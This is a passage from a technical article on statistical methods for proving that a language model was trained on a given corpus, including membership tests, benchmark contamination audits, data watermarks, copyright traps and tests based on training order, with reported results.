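where U and U′ are scores of random documents from her corpus, and V and V′ are scores from the calibration set. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To obtain a p-value, the program repeatedly shuffles which documents belong to which group and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. Unlike a t-test, this test can detect a case in which Bob used a minority of the documents and changed the shape of the distribution more than its average. But the energy distance has no direction. Alice's documents could also differ from the calibration set because they look *less* like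 training data, so she should check which way the scores moved before accusing anyone.

Alice then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to list the suspected documents. She chooses a false discovery rate q, the average share of the list that she will tolerate being wrong. She sorts the p-values of her m documents from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no greater than rq/m, and names the first r documents. Suppose q = 0.1 and five documents have calibrated p-values of 0.005, 0.03, 0.055, 0.2 and 0.6. The thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so she names the first three documents. The guarantee is an average over repeated audits and does not mean that each document on the list has a 90% chance of being a member.

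All these guarantees require the calibration documents to be exchangeable with the non-members in Alice's corpus. Niu and colleagues also prove that if this is only approximately true, the bound on each error rate rises by at most δ, the largest difference in the probability of any event between the actual joint distribution of scores and one that satisfies the condition. If δ is 0.05, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% has a true rate of at most 6%.

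This helps Alice less than it seems to, because δ covers all the scores together and small differences add up. In the earlier example, each group has 2,600 texts and the groups differ in style by 0.1 standard deviations. If the groups were exchangeable, her texts would have the lower average at most half the time. With this difference in style, they would almost always have the lower average, so δ is at least about 0.5 and the guarantee is worthless. She also cannot measure δ directly, because she does not know which of her documents are non-members.

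### How much of the training data the lists recover

Niu and colleagues tested the framework on 1,000 randomly assembled collections in each setting, with 30, 50 or 100 documents per collection. The table shows the results for collections in which half of the documents were members. The energy test used a 5% significance level, and the lists used a false discovery rate of 10%.

| Documents | Training under test | Collections flagged | Members named |
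|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | Pythia pretraining | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web texts | ten epochs of fine-tuning | 96.7% to 100% | under 33% |
| Medical questions and answers | two epochs of fine-tuning | 100% | about 75% |

For arXiv papers, the lower rate is for collections of 30 and the higher one is for collections of 100. A hundred papers were enough, rather than the thousands of texts estimated earlier, because the framework's score for a whole paper had an AUC of about 0.755. Identifying individual papers was much harder, and even when every paper in the collection was a member, the lists contained only 11% to 13% of them. A publisher could therefore have strong evidence that Bob used its archive but still be unable to identify most of the articles he took.

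The share of wrongly named documents stayed below 10% in the main experiments but exceeded it in one check on the medical data, where only a tenth of the tested records were members and the researchers had filled the calibration set with unusually long answers. Alice could easily make the same mistake if she calibrated short news reports against long features.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, also rank each text among known non-members and apply Benjamini–Hochberg, but try to make the list longer. The standard procedure is stricter than necessary when many of the texts are members. If 60% of Alice's texts are non-members, a target of 10% limits the average share of errors in the list to 6%.

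Liu and colleagues estimate the share of non-members from p-values near 1. Suppose Alice tests 1,000 texts. If none were members, about 100 p-values would fall between 0.9 and 1. If only 60 do, and members seldom have such high p-values, about 60% of her texts are non-members. She can then multiply every p-value by 0.6, which turns 0.03 into 0.018. Liu and colleagues use a more refined estimate, based on the density of p-values right next to 1. Their guarantee holds in the limit as the number of texts grows, whereas the guarantee in Niu and colleagues' framework also covers small collections. However, Liu and colleagues' basic method needs no texts already known to be members.

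On WikiMIA, with a target error rate of 5%, their lists for a Pythia model had an actual error rate of 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. Both methods used gradients in this comparison, so they needed access to the model's weights. Rescaling the p-values also lengthened the lists. For GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, it raised the share of members found with Min-K% from 1.7% to 5.9% at a target error rate of 10%, and from 52% to 86% at a target of 50%. At the 50% target, however, half the texts on a list could be non-members.

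Alice might not get the good error control seen on WikiMIA. All the non-members in that benchmark are recent articles, so those in the calibration set match those under test. If she tests an archive from 2015, the articles Bob didn't use are also from 2015. Calibrating with articles from 2026 would break the assumption the guarantee depends on, and she would get no warning.

### What happened in 335 evaluations

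*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 open models with known training data and up to 27 billion parameters. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%), with inconclusive CoDeC scores counted as failures.

| Models and data | Maini and colleagues' method | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
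| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, three datasets | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

These totals make the methods look better than they are, because most of the evaluations used data the model had not trained on. Answering "not trained" every time would have been right in 96 of the 144 cases in the first column. Maini and colleagues' method detected 23 of the 48 datasets that models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 that they had not.

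The method did best on Pythia, where the held-out text came from a random split of the Pile. At all four model sizes, it detected training on three of the four parts but missed the fourth, web pages from Common Crawl. It flagged none of the non-member sets, but all 16 of their p-values were 0.98 or higher. Well-matched non-member sets should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Something other than chance made these sets look less like training data than the comparison text, so the absence of false positives is weak evidence of the method's normal error rate.

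The auditors tested OLMo 2 using each benchmark's test questions as held-out text for its training questions. AI2 had trained the models on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The method flagged all three at every model size. Because it also flagged the two benchmarks AI2 had not used, its correct result for GSM8K is weak evidence.

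The Polish models are an even clearer case. The method flagged one dataset, used in a late stage of training called alignment, for all eleven models, even though five of them were base models that had not been through that stage. The difference must therefore have come from the texts. Alice can run the same check by applying her test to a model released before she published her corpus. If the p-value is small there too, she has found a difference in style. The method also missed a lot of training that did happen. It detected only one of twelve cases with the Polish instruction data, and it missed the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, for all seven medical models.

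Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because benchmarks are small. With only 2,000 texts from each part of the Pile, the generator wrote unconvincing endings. The text-only classifier could recognise them with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. The method missed all 16 training sets and wrongly flagged four non-member sets. The auditors also generated endings of 128 tokens, although the method's developers had limited whole snippets to 64 because shorter endings were more realistic. With the developers' own synthetic text, which came from a generator with far more training data, correct answers rose from 12 to 23 of 32 and the false positives disappeared. The method still missed Common Crawl and Stack Exchange at every model size. On OLMo 2 it was right in 13 of 15 cases, but 12 of the 15 were non-members and it detected only one of the other three.

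CoDeC could not identify which split of a dataset a model had trained on. On Pythia, it gave high scores to the training and test splits of all four parts of the Pile, so it was wrong on half of them. On OLMo 2, its score for the GSM8K training questions fell from 0.86 for the smallest model to 0.56 for the middle one and 0.17 for the largest, although all three had trained on them. But averaged over many datasets, the scores followed a sensible order, with pretraining sources highest and benchmarks used only for evaluation lowest. That could help Alice decide which models to examine more closely.

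The auditors also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data is not fully public. On GSM8K, Maini and colleagues' method flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. The auditors infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on the GSM8K training questions. Comparing several models on the same texts is more informative than testing one, because the difference between the two splits is the same for every model. But Maini and colleagues' method missed 25 of 48 known cases of training, so its result alone is not enough to rule out that Gemma 3 was trained on those questions.

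## Marking a corpus before it is published

Dataset inference often fails because the held-out text differs from the suspect text in ways that have nothing to do with training. Alice can avoid this problem for documents she has not yet published by adding a randomly chosen mark, such as one of 1,000 candidate strings. The strings she did not choose serve as the held-out text, and the rank bound gives her a valid p-value without any knowledge of Bob's data. Bob's other documents may make some strings easier to predict than others, but this does not bias the test because Alice chose her string at random.

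### Random strings and copyright traps

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) append one random sequence of characters to every document in a collection. Once a model is released, the collection's owner computes its average loss per token on the planted string and on many unplanted strings from the same random generator. If the planted string has the lowest loss of 1,000 strings, the p-value is at most 0.001. The owner can generate more strings at any time, so only the available computing power limits how small the p-value can get. But the test requires token probabilities, which many services do not provide.

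In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the planted string often had a lower loss than every unplanted one, so they reported a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the planted string's loss and the average of the others. A Z-score of −4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003 if the losses follow a bell curve. A p-value computed from the planted string's rank doesn't depend on that assumption.

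In experiments with small models trained on parts of the Pile, marking more documents made the mark easier to detect up to about 200 documents, with little gain after that. Longer strings also helped, because the average loss over 80 tokens varies less from string to string than the average over 20, so the same drop in loss is easier to detect. With 256 marked documents, adding more training data weakened the mark in a model with 70 million parameters but had almost no effect in one with 410 million.

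A test on BLOOM, a much larger open model with 176 billion parameters, used strings that were already in its training data. These were hashes in Stack Exchange posts, which are random-looking strings computed from files. Detection was reliable, meaning a Z-score below −2 (a p-value of about 0.02), for hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the 341 billion tokens of training data. A result at that threshold is weak support for an accusation. Some 128-character hashes stood out by more than ten standard deviations, one of them after only 12 occurrences. Two others gave weak results despite many occurrences, because most of these were in a single document. Someone marking a corpus should therefore spread the string across many documents.

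Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to books. They used a language model to write short passages, called traps, and inserted a different one into each of thousands of public-domain books. Their partners then trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens that included these books. The table gives the AUC for telling planted traps from unplanted ones, using the ratio of CroissantLLM's loss to a reference model's loss.

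| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest trap with the most repetitions worked reasonably well, and it added 100,000 tokens to a book, roughly doubling the length of an average one. CroissantLLM probably needed so many more repetitions than BLOOM because it is much smaller and was trained on far more data. Among the longest, most repeated traps, those with unusual wording were easier to detect (AUC of about 0.8) than the most predictable ones (0.65).

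As Zhang and colleagues point out, the copyright-trap study did not use a rank test or bound the false positive rate. Alice could do both by generating 1,000 traps and publishing one at random. But with an AUC of 0.748, about a quarter of the unplanted traps would on average score better than hers, so her p-value would typically be about 0.25. She would therefore need to combine evidence from several books, each with its own trap. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, 15 books would give her a 90% chance of detection at the 1% level.

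Wei and colleagues also tested a mark that readers cannot see. It replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", and a secret random seed determines which letters to replace in each word. With 256 marked documents, the mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 tokens. Unlike random strings, which did not interfere with one another, it became weaker when several owners marked separate collections. Most words have only a few possible spellings of this kind, so the model soon trained on nearly all of them, including those an owner needed to keep out of training for comparison.

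### Publishing one of several rephrasings

Alice can also randomise the wording itself by writing two versions of each document, flipping a coin to choose which to publish, and keeping the other private. If Bob's model is independent of the coin flips, it has a 50% chance of predicting the published version of each document better. This is true even if one version is much more fluent, because the coin was equally likely to select either. Suppose the model predicts the published version better for 65 of 100 documents. Alice's p-value is the probability of at least 65 heads in 100 fair flips, which is about 0.0018. If training raised the model's chance of favouring the published version to only 55%, she would need about 1,300 documents for a 90% chance of detection at the 1% significance level.

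STAMP, which Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi proposed in 2025, also compares published and private rephrasings, but it makes one random choice for the whole dataset. A language model rephrases every document several times, using a different secret key each time to influence its choice of words. Alice picks one key at random and publishes the versions made with it. She then runs a paired t-test to see whether Bob's model gives the published versions lower perplexity than the private ones.

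The t-test treats 1,000 documents as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, although Alice drew only one public key. If Bob's model happens to give higher probability to the words that key favours, all her published versions gain a small advantage. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, measured the effect by drawing 1,000 random sets of keys and testing models that had not trained on the data. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate reached 15.8%, and it was also too high with the outlier trimming proposed for STAMP.

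Ranking the public key among eight private keys would give a valid test, but p could not be smaller than 1/9. Alice can get a much smaller p by keeping STAMP's rephrasings and choosing at random which one to publish for each document. Like STAMP, this test needs token probabilities, because she has to score the versions under Bob's model.

### Watermarks that pass into a trained model

The keys in STAMP belong to text watermarks, which developers designed to identify machine-written text. In the scheme Sander and colleagues used for their main experiments, a program combines the last two tokens with Alice's secret key to select a quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model writes them more often. A model fine-tuned on watermarked text acquires a slight preference for the same green tokens after the same pairs of tokens, an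 effect Sander and colleagues call radioactivity.

To test Bob's model, Alice counts the green tokens in its output. If his model is independent of her key, each distinct sequence of three tokens has a one in four chance of ending in a green token. She would expect 2,500 green tokens among 10,000 distinct sequences, with a standard deviation of about 43. If she finds 2,650, the binomial distribution gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

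This calculation requires Alice to count each sequence only once. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sequences are the same common phrase. The key determines whether the phrase's last token is green, so there is a one in four chance that all 200 are green, and otherwise none are. If they are green, the expected number of green tokens rises from 2,500 to 2,650, and the p-value will typically be about 0.0003 even if Bob is innocent.

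The prompt can also produce false positives. If Alice prompts Bob's model with her own watermarked text, the model may copy phrases from it, and those phrases contain extra green tokens because her model wrote them. She must therefore ignore any output token whose two preceding tokens also appear together in the prompt. Sander and colleagues tested replies from a model that had not trained on watermarked text. When they counted each sequence once but did not exclude pairs from the prompt, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. When they also excluded those pairs, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a valid test.

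If Alice has the model's weights, she can use a stronger test. She runs watermarked text through Bob's model and checks whether its top prediction at each position is green. This recreates the contexts in which the watermark influenced the original text. As before, she must skip any pair that has already appeared in the model's input.

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, varying the share that came from a watermarked chatbot. When the chatbot's owner had kept copies of the texts used for training, a 1% share was enough for the test to give p-values below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the model's weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ with its replies alone. Without copies, the owner could test with new watermarked text of the same kind, but p-values below 10⁻⁵ then required a share of 5% with the weights and about 10% with replies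 alone. The replies totaled about 1.5 million tokens, of which 600,000 were usable after filtering.

Training on watermarked text is easier to detect when the watermark's green list depends on fewer preceding tokens. Even when the model had trained entirely on watermarked text, the average p-value from its replies rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer contexts recur less often, so the model has fewer chances to learn what follows them.

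*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which applies radioactivity to a human-written corpus. Before publication, Alice has a language model rewrite her documents with SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. She later prompts Bob's model and scores its replies for the watermark only at the most uncertain positions, where several words would fit and a watermark has more influence. She estimates this uncertainty with a separate model, so she needs only the replies from Bob's model. The average watermark score should be 1/2 if his model is independent of her key.

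Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each of four rewritten datasets. Ten of the twelve p-values were below 10⁻⁸, and the other two were 0.03 and 0.05. They then trained one model further on 2.94 million unmarked examples, and the p-value rose from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶. They also got strong detections when they rewrote only half of the training examples.

The p-values may be less exact than they look. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran twelve tests on models that had not trained on watermarked text and reported that none was significant. But six of the twelve p-values were 0.98 or higher, and a valid test would produce a value that high only about once in fifty times. TRACE's algorithm has no step for removing repeated phrases, which could explain the excess. All three models had p-values of at least 0.98 on one dataset, which might happen if they shared common phrases that scored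 low under that dataset's key. With another key, the same phrases could produce a low p-value for a model that had not trained on the watermarked text.

### Word pairs and invented facts

Huang and colleagues developed a mark that gives an exact p-value even when phrases repeat. They take fairly common words from a dataset, draw 250 pairs at random as a secret key, and have GPT-5 edit the documents so that the words in each pair appear together more often. For instance, they edited a question about an activity that protects animals' habitats to mention an "action by people on the planet", which added "people" and "planet", each paired in the key with a word in the question.

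Alice then asks Bob's model thousands of times to write a question. For every possible pair of words, she measures how strongly the two are associated in the replies, subtracts the same measure for her original dataset, and checks whether the difference exceeds a threshold. If 10% of all pairs exceed it, she would expect about 25 of her 250 secret pairs to do so by chance. If 40 do, the p-value is about 0.002. This is the probability that a random key would have done at least as well on the same replies, so it remains valid even if the replies are repetitive.

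In tests on four models and three benchmarks, Huang and colleagues detected their mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. Using only the models' replies, TRACE succeeded in 36 runs and the original radioactivity test in 10. STAMP, which had access to token probabilities, had a median p-value below 0.01 in only three of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. When Huang and colleagues tried 1,000 random keys on unmarked models, their test's false positive rate stayed close to or below its nominal level.

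Alice could also plant a false fact. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes such marks, which an auditor can check by asking the finished model factual questions. If Alice invents three inventors and draws each one's home town at random from a list of 20, a model that is independent of her draws has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of naming all three correctly. But readers may repeat a believable fact on other sites, which breaks the independence assumption just as other people's writing about Harry Potter did.

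### Secret prompts and secret replies

Bouaziz and colleagues train a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt without including the reply in the training data. The corpus owner draws a long prompt and a short reply at random from the model's vocabulary, then publishes texts constructed to push the model's weights in the same direction as training on that prompt and reply would. Because the reply never appears in the training data, the model's developer cannot find it by searching, and a filter that stops the model from repeating training text will not block it.

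To test the model, Alice enters the secret prompt and checks whether the first token of the secret reply is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. She then adds the correct token to the prompt and checks the next one the same way. Bouaziz and colleagues used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a model independent of her draw has a 20/49,136 chance of success at each step, or about 0.04%, and its number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With four secret replies of five tokens each, two successes out of 20 would give a p-value of about 0.00003.

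The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, although the planted texts made up less than 0.005% of its training data. The number of planted tokens seemed to matter more than their share of the training data. With about 120,000 planted tokens, a smaller model ranked 25% of the secret reply's tokens among its top 20 predictions when trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens, and 20% when trained on 20 billion. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of other text did not weaken the effect.

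Alice can compute an exact p-value only if she knows how Bob's model divides text into tokens. In a trial with a different tokenizer, the model still learned much of the secret reply, but the binomial calculation no longer applied. The planted texts are also gibberish, and a standard classifier for filtering low-quality text flagged all of them.

### What a mark costs

These studies used very different amounts of marked text:

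| Mark | Access used | Amount of marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | token probabilities | about 90 occurrences in BLOOM's training data |
| Copyright trap | token probabilities | 1,000 repetitions of 100 tokens, for an AUC of 0.748 |
| STAMP | token probabilities | 1,000 questions, with mixed results after three epochs of fine-tuning |
| Radioactivity | weights or replies | 1% of fine-tuning data if Alice has copies, otherwise 5% to 10% |
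| TRACE | replies | 50% or 100% of fine-tuning examples |
| Word pairs | replies | 3.3% of fine-tuning tokens, or 0.7% for two larger models |
| Secret prompt and reply | top 20 predictions | about 120,000 tokens, under 0.005% of pretraining data |

The percentages for fine-tuning are a poor guide to pretraining, where 1% of a 10-trillion-token collection would be 100 billion tokens, more text than most publishers own. Huang and colleagues tested their mark only in fine-tuning. There is better evidence that random strings, copyright traps and secret prompts work in pretraining, but the models tested were either much smaller than current commercial ones or, like BLOOM, older.

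Repeating a mark makes it easier for a model to learn but also easier for developers to remove, since they often delete duplicates before training. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues argue that most developers compare whole documents, which would leave in place a passage repeated across otherwise different articles. A program that looks for repeated passages would delete it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes marks that vary slightly from copy to copy. An invented fact used as a mark can also be worded differently each time.

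Meeus, Shilov and colleagues confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler behind the public web archive Common Crawl, picks up strings hidden in a web page's code. But Bob may lose them if he extracts only the visible article, and he would erase the Unicode mark if he converted lookalike letters back to ordinary ones. Marks in the wording are harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues randomly deleted words from a marked benchmark at a rate of 0.2, the average p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.008.

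But changing the wording can damage the text. When Huang and colleagues used another model to check their edited MMLU questions, it classified 96% as keeping the correct answer, compared with 82% of rewrites made with the watermark used in STAMP. Unicode lookalikes look the same to people, but they lowered one Llama model's accuracy on MMLU from 52% to 41%. A benchmark maintainer could hardly accept that drop, but a news site might prefer hidden strings to letting a model rewrite its reporting.

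Alice must also mark her text before Bob collects it. If he downloaded her archive last year, or uses an old copy from Common Crawl, marking her site today will not help her show that he trained on it. And if he knows which kind of mark she uses, he can look for it and remove it, so failing to detect a mark does not show that he left her documents out of the training data.

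## Testing by the order of the data

Even if Alice never marked her corpus, she may be able to test Bob's model if she published the entries in a random order. Suppose she shuffled 1,000 exercises and put them online in a single file. Every order was equally likely, so a model with no connection to the file is no more likely to favour hers than any other. But if Bob trained on the file, his model may have learned that the exercise about the harbour crane follows the one about the lighthouse. Alice can test for this by comparing her order with other orders of the same exercises, so she needs no held-out text.

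### Shuffling a published benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test for benchmarks. The test joins the questions into one long text in the published order and computes its log-likelihood, then does the same for many shuffled versions. The p-value follows the same formula as in Cooper and colleagues' test, with shuffled versions in place of the controls. If four of 999 shuffled versions score higher than Alice's order, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. All the versions contain the same questions, so differences in date, topic or difficulty cannot explain the result. The test needs token probabilities, and getting a small p-value takes a lot of computation because Alice has to score the whole file again for every shuffle. The published order must also score higher than nearly all the others, and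 a model may assign higher probability to some orders for unrelated reasons, such as near-duplicate questions standing next to each other.

Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that cuts the file into blocks of consecutive questions, called shards, and shuffles only within each shard. For each shard, it subtracts the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from the log-likelihood of the published version. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across shards is above zero. Suppose Alice has 50 shards of 20 exercises, with an average difference of 0.8 nats and a standard deviation of 2 nats. Then t = 0.8/(2/√50) = 2.83, and the p-value is about 0.003. If the average difference were 3 nats, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁴. The simple permutation test would need about 100 trillion shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

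The sharded test has a weaker guarantee than the permutation test, which is valid for any number of shuffles. The sharded test's p-value comes from a t-test and is approximate, but it becomes accurate as the number of shards grows. The proof also assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution.

To measure the power of both tests, Oren and colleagues inserted ten test sets, each with 500 to about 1,500 questions, into a training set of 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on it.

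| Copies of the test set in the training data | Test sets | p-value, permutation test | p-value, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01 | too small for the program to represent |

The permutation test used 100 shuffles, so 0.01 was the lowest p-value it could give. Neither test could detect a single copy of a test set. In another experiment with one, two, four or seven copies, the sharded test detected some test sets with two copies and became fairly reliable at around four.

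Oren and colleagues then applied the sharded test to four public models and eight benchmarks. Almost all the p-values were unremarkable. The lowest was 0.001, for the model Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But they made 31 comparisons, and the chance that at least one of that many valid tests gives a p-value that low is about 3%. The researchers did not treat the result as proof.

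### When the published order is not random

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which here means that every order of the questions was equally likely. Many files violate this assumption. For example, a maintainer may have sorted the questions by subject, numbered them, or grouped questions about the same passage. Any competent model will then assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, because each question helps it predict the next. As a result, the test will indicate that Bob trained on the file even if he never used it.

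MMLU, the collection of exam questions, consists of 57 separate files. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of them were not exchangeable, because the test flagged them for two models that could not have trained on MMLU. These were GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM, whose developers trained it only on biomedical literature. After removing the 14 files, the researchers combined the p-values for the other 43 and got 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They considered these results suggestive at most, because a filter based on two control models may miss other files that are not exchangeable.

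A maintainer can remove doubt about whether the examples are exchangeable by shuffling the file before publication and recording how she did it, as Oren and colleagues recommend. The permutation test then has the same guarantee as the rank bound.

Even with a shuffled file, the test detects only training on the questions in their published order. If Bob collected them from separate web pages, or shuffled them himself, his model has learned nothing about Alice's order. A high p-value is therefore poor evidence that he avoided the benchmark.

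### The order of a training run

A developer makes a much larger random choice when she trains a model, because she usually shuffles the whole collection and trains on millions or billions of examples in that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this shuffle to test whether Bob's model was derived from Alice's. If it was, it should give slightly higher probabilities to examples used late in Alice's training run than to those used early. If Bob's model is independent of that run, the order of the examples should make no difference.

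Alice takes a random sample of n examples from her training data, notes the position of each in the run, and obtains its log-likelihood under Bob's model. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a test statistic that measures how strongly log-likelihood rises with position.
2. Reassign the positions to the examples at random and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the second step m times.
4. Divide one plus the number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one by m + 1.

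This p-value is valid for the same reason as the rank bound. If Bob's model is independent of Alice's order, the statistic for her real shuffle is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. (The formula printed in the paper's algorithm is lower by 1/(m + 1) and can return a p-value of zero, which contradicts the paper's theorem.) The content of the training data does not matter, because Alice's shuffle was as likely to put an easy example early as late. Alice can also publish her data, her order and the details of the test without weakening it, whereas dataset inference fails if Bob obtains the held-out text and trains on it.

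The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the ranking of the examples by log-likelihood with their ranking by position. It equals 1 if the two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five examples, in training order, have average log-likelihoods of −2.9, −2.5, −2.7, −2.4 and −2.2. Their ranks from lowest to highest are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. With d as the difference between an example's two ranks,

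ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Five examples have 120 possible orders. Only five of these give a correlation of 0.9 or more, namely the perfect order and the four that swap two neighbours. The exact p-value is therefore 5/120, or 0.042.

With a large sample, Alice cannot run through all the orders, and with m random shuffles her p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1). Kuditipudi and colleagues instead convert the correlation into

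t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and look up the p-value in the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. They describe the results as exact, but this formula is an approximation for large samples. In the example with five texts, it gives a p-value of 0.019, less than half the correct one. With 100,000 texts the error is negligible for any threshold Alice is likely to use.

By this formula, even a very weak correlation can produce strong evidence with enough examples. If ρ is 0.01, t is about 3.2 with 100,000 examples, for a p-value of about 0.0008. With a million examples, t is 10 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, most correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1. When the correlation is that weak, we can learn almost nothing about any single example from its position, so the test could never show that Bob's model was trained on one particular text.

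Alice should not take a figure like 10⁻²³ literally, because a mistake in her records is far more likely than that. Her main assumption is that she shuffled the examples she is testing. Developers often train in phases, for example on general web text first and on mathematics and code near the end. If Alice mixed the phases in one test, any model that predicts code better than web text would show a positive correlation, so she should test each phase separately. If she shuffled whole documents and then cut them into sequences, she should also sample only one sequence from each document, because the shuffle kept sequences from the same document together.

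### Subtracting a reference model

Log-likelihood varies mostly because the texts differ, and this variation hides the small effect of order. As with scores for a single text, Alice can correct for this with a reference model, by correlating position with the log-likelihood ratio instead of the log-likelihood.

Suppose the log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and their correlation with position is 0.002. If subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 without changing the effect of order, the correlation rises to 0.01. Because t grows with ρ√n, Alice needs a twenty-fifth as many examples. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that using a reference model reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

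How much it helps depends on how closely the reference model resembles the one under test. These are the p-values for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated corpus, using 20 million tokens of its training data:

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Pythia 6.9B, trained on the original corpus | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Pythia 160M | 0.001 |
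| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |

The best reference was a model of the same size and design, trained on almost the same data in a different order. Most developers do not have such a model, and training one could cost as much as training the original. A model from another company still helps, but Alice would need many more queries to get comparable evidence.

A poor reference model reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false accusations, as long as it is independent of the order of Alice's training data. An earlier checkpoint of her model would not be independent. If she used a copy saved halfway through training, it would assign higher probabilities to examples from the first half of the run. Dividing by those probabilities would make the later examples look better predicted under any model, including one unrelated to hers.

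### Results on 41 derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 publicly available models derived from Pythia or OLMo, with about 1 to 12 billion parameters. Others had modified these models as Bob might, by fine-tuning them on instructions or conversations, training them on human preferences, or averaging the weights of several versions. They used a sample of 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for the Pythia derivatives and one to five million for the OLMo derivatives.

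The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for 34 of the 41 models. The paper's abstract mentions six exceptions, but its tables contain seven. Three are OLMo derivatives, with p-values between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would still be strong evidence. The other four are Pythia derivatives with 1.4 billion parameters, and their p-values are 5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64.

After fine-tuning, the three Pythia derivatives that the test largely missed were much worse at predicting their original training data. Their average loss on it was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the base models, so their perplexity had risen from about 20 to between 90 and 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that Bob can escape detection only by making his model much worse. That may be too optimistic for Alice, because a model that Bob has specialised for one task could predict web pages badly and still do everything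 he needs.

The test also worked as expected when there was nothing to detect. Each of the 29 Pythia derivatives descends from a model trained on either the original or the deduplicated corpus, and the researchers also tested it against the training order of the other version. The lowest of these 29 p-values was 0.014. If all the tests were valid and independent, a value that low would appear about one time in three. The researchers found no p-value below 0.1 for six models from separate training runs, including Llama 3 and a Pythia model trained with a different random seed.

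One result contradicted the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, an EleutherAI model that researchers commonly use to study how models develop during training. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of the deduplicated corpus and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original. Kuditipudi and colleagues infer that the model was trained on the original corpus and mislabelled. Anyone who compared it with the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model to study the effect of deduplication was probably comparing two models trained on the same data.

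### Training for longer

Bob could try to hide the original data order by training the model on much more text. To simulate this, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 140,000 of its training run for the order of the data from the first 70,000 steps. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁶ with only 40,000 sequences. The evidence was weaker for smaller models.

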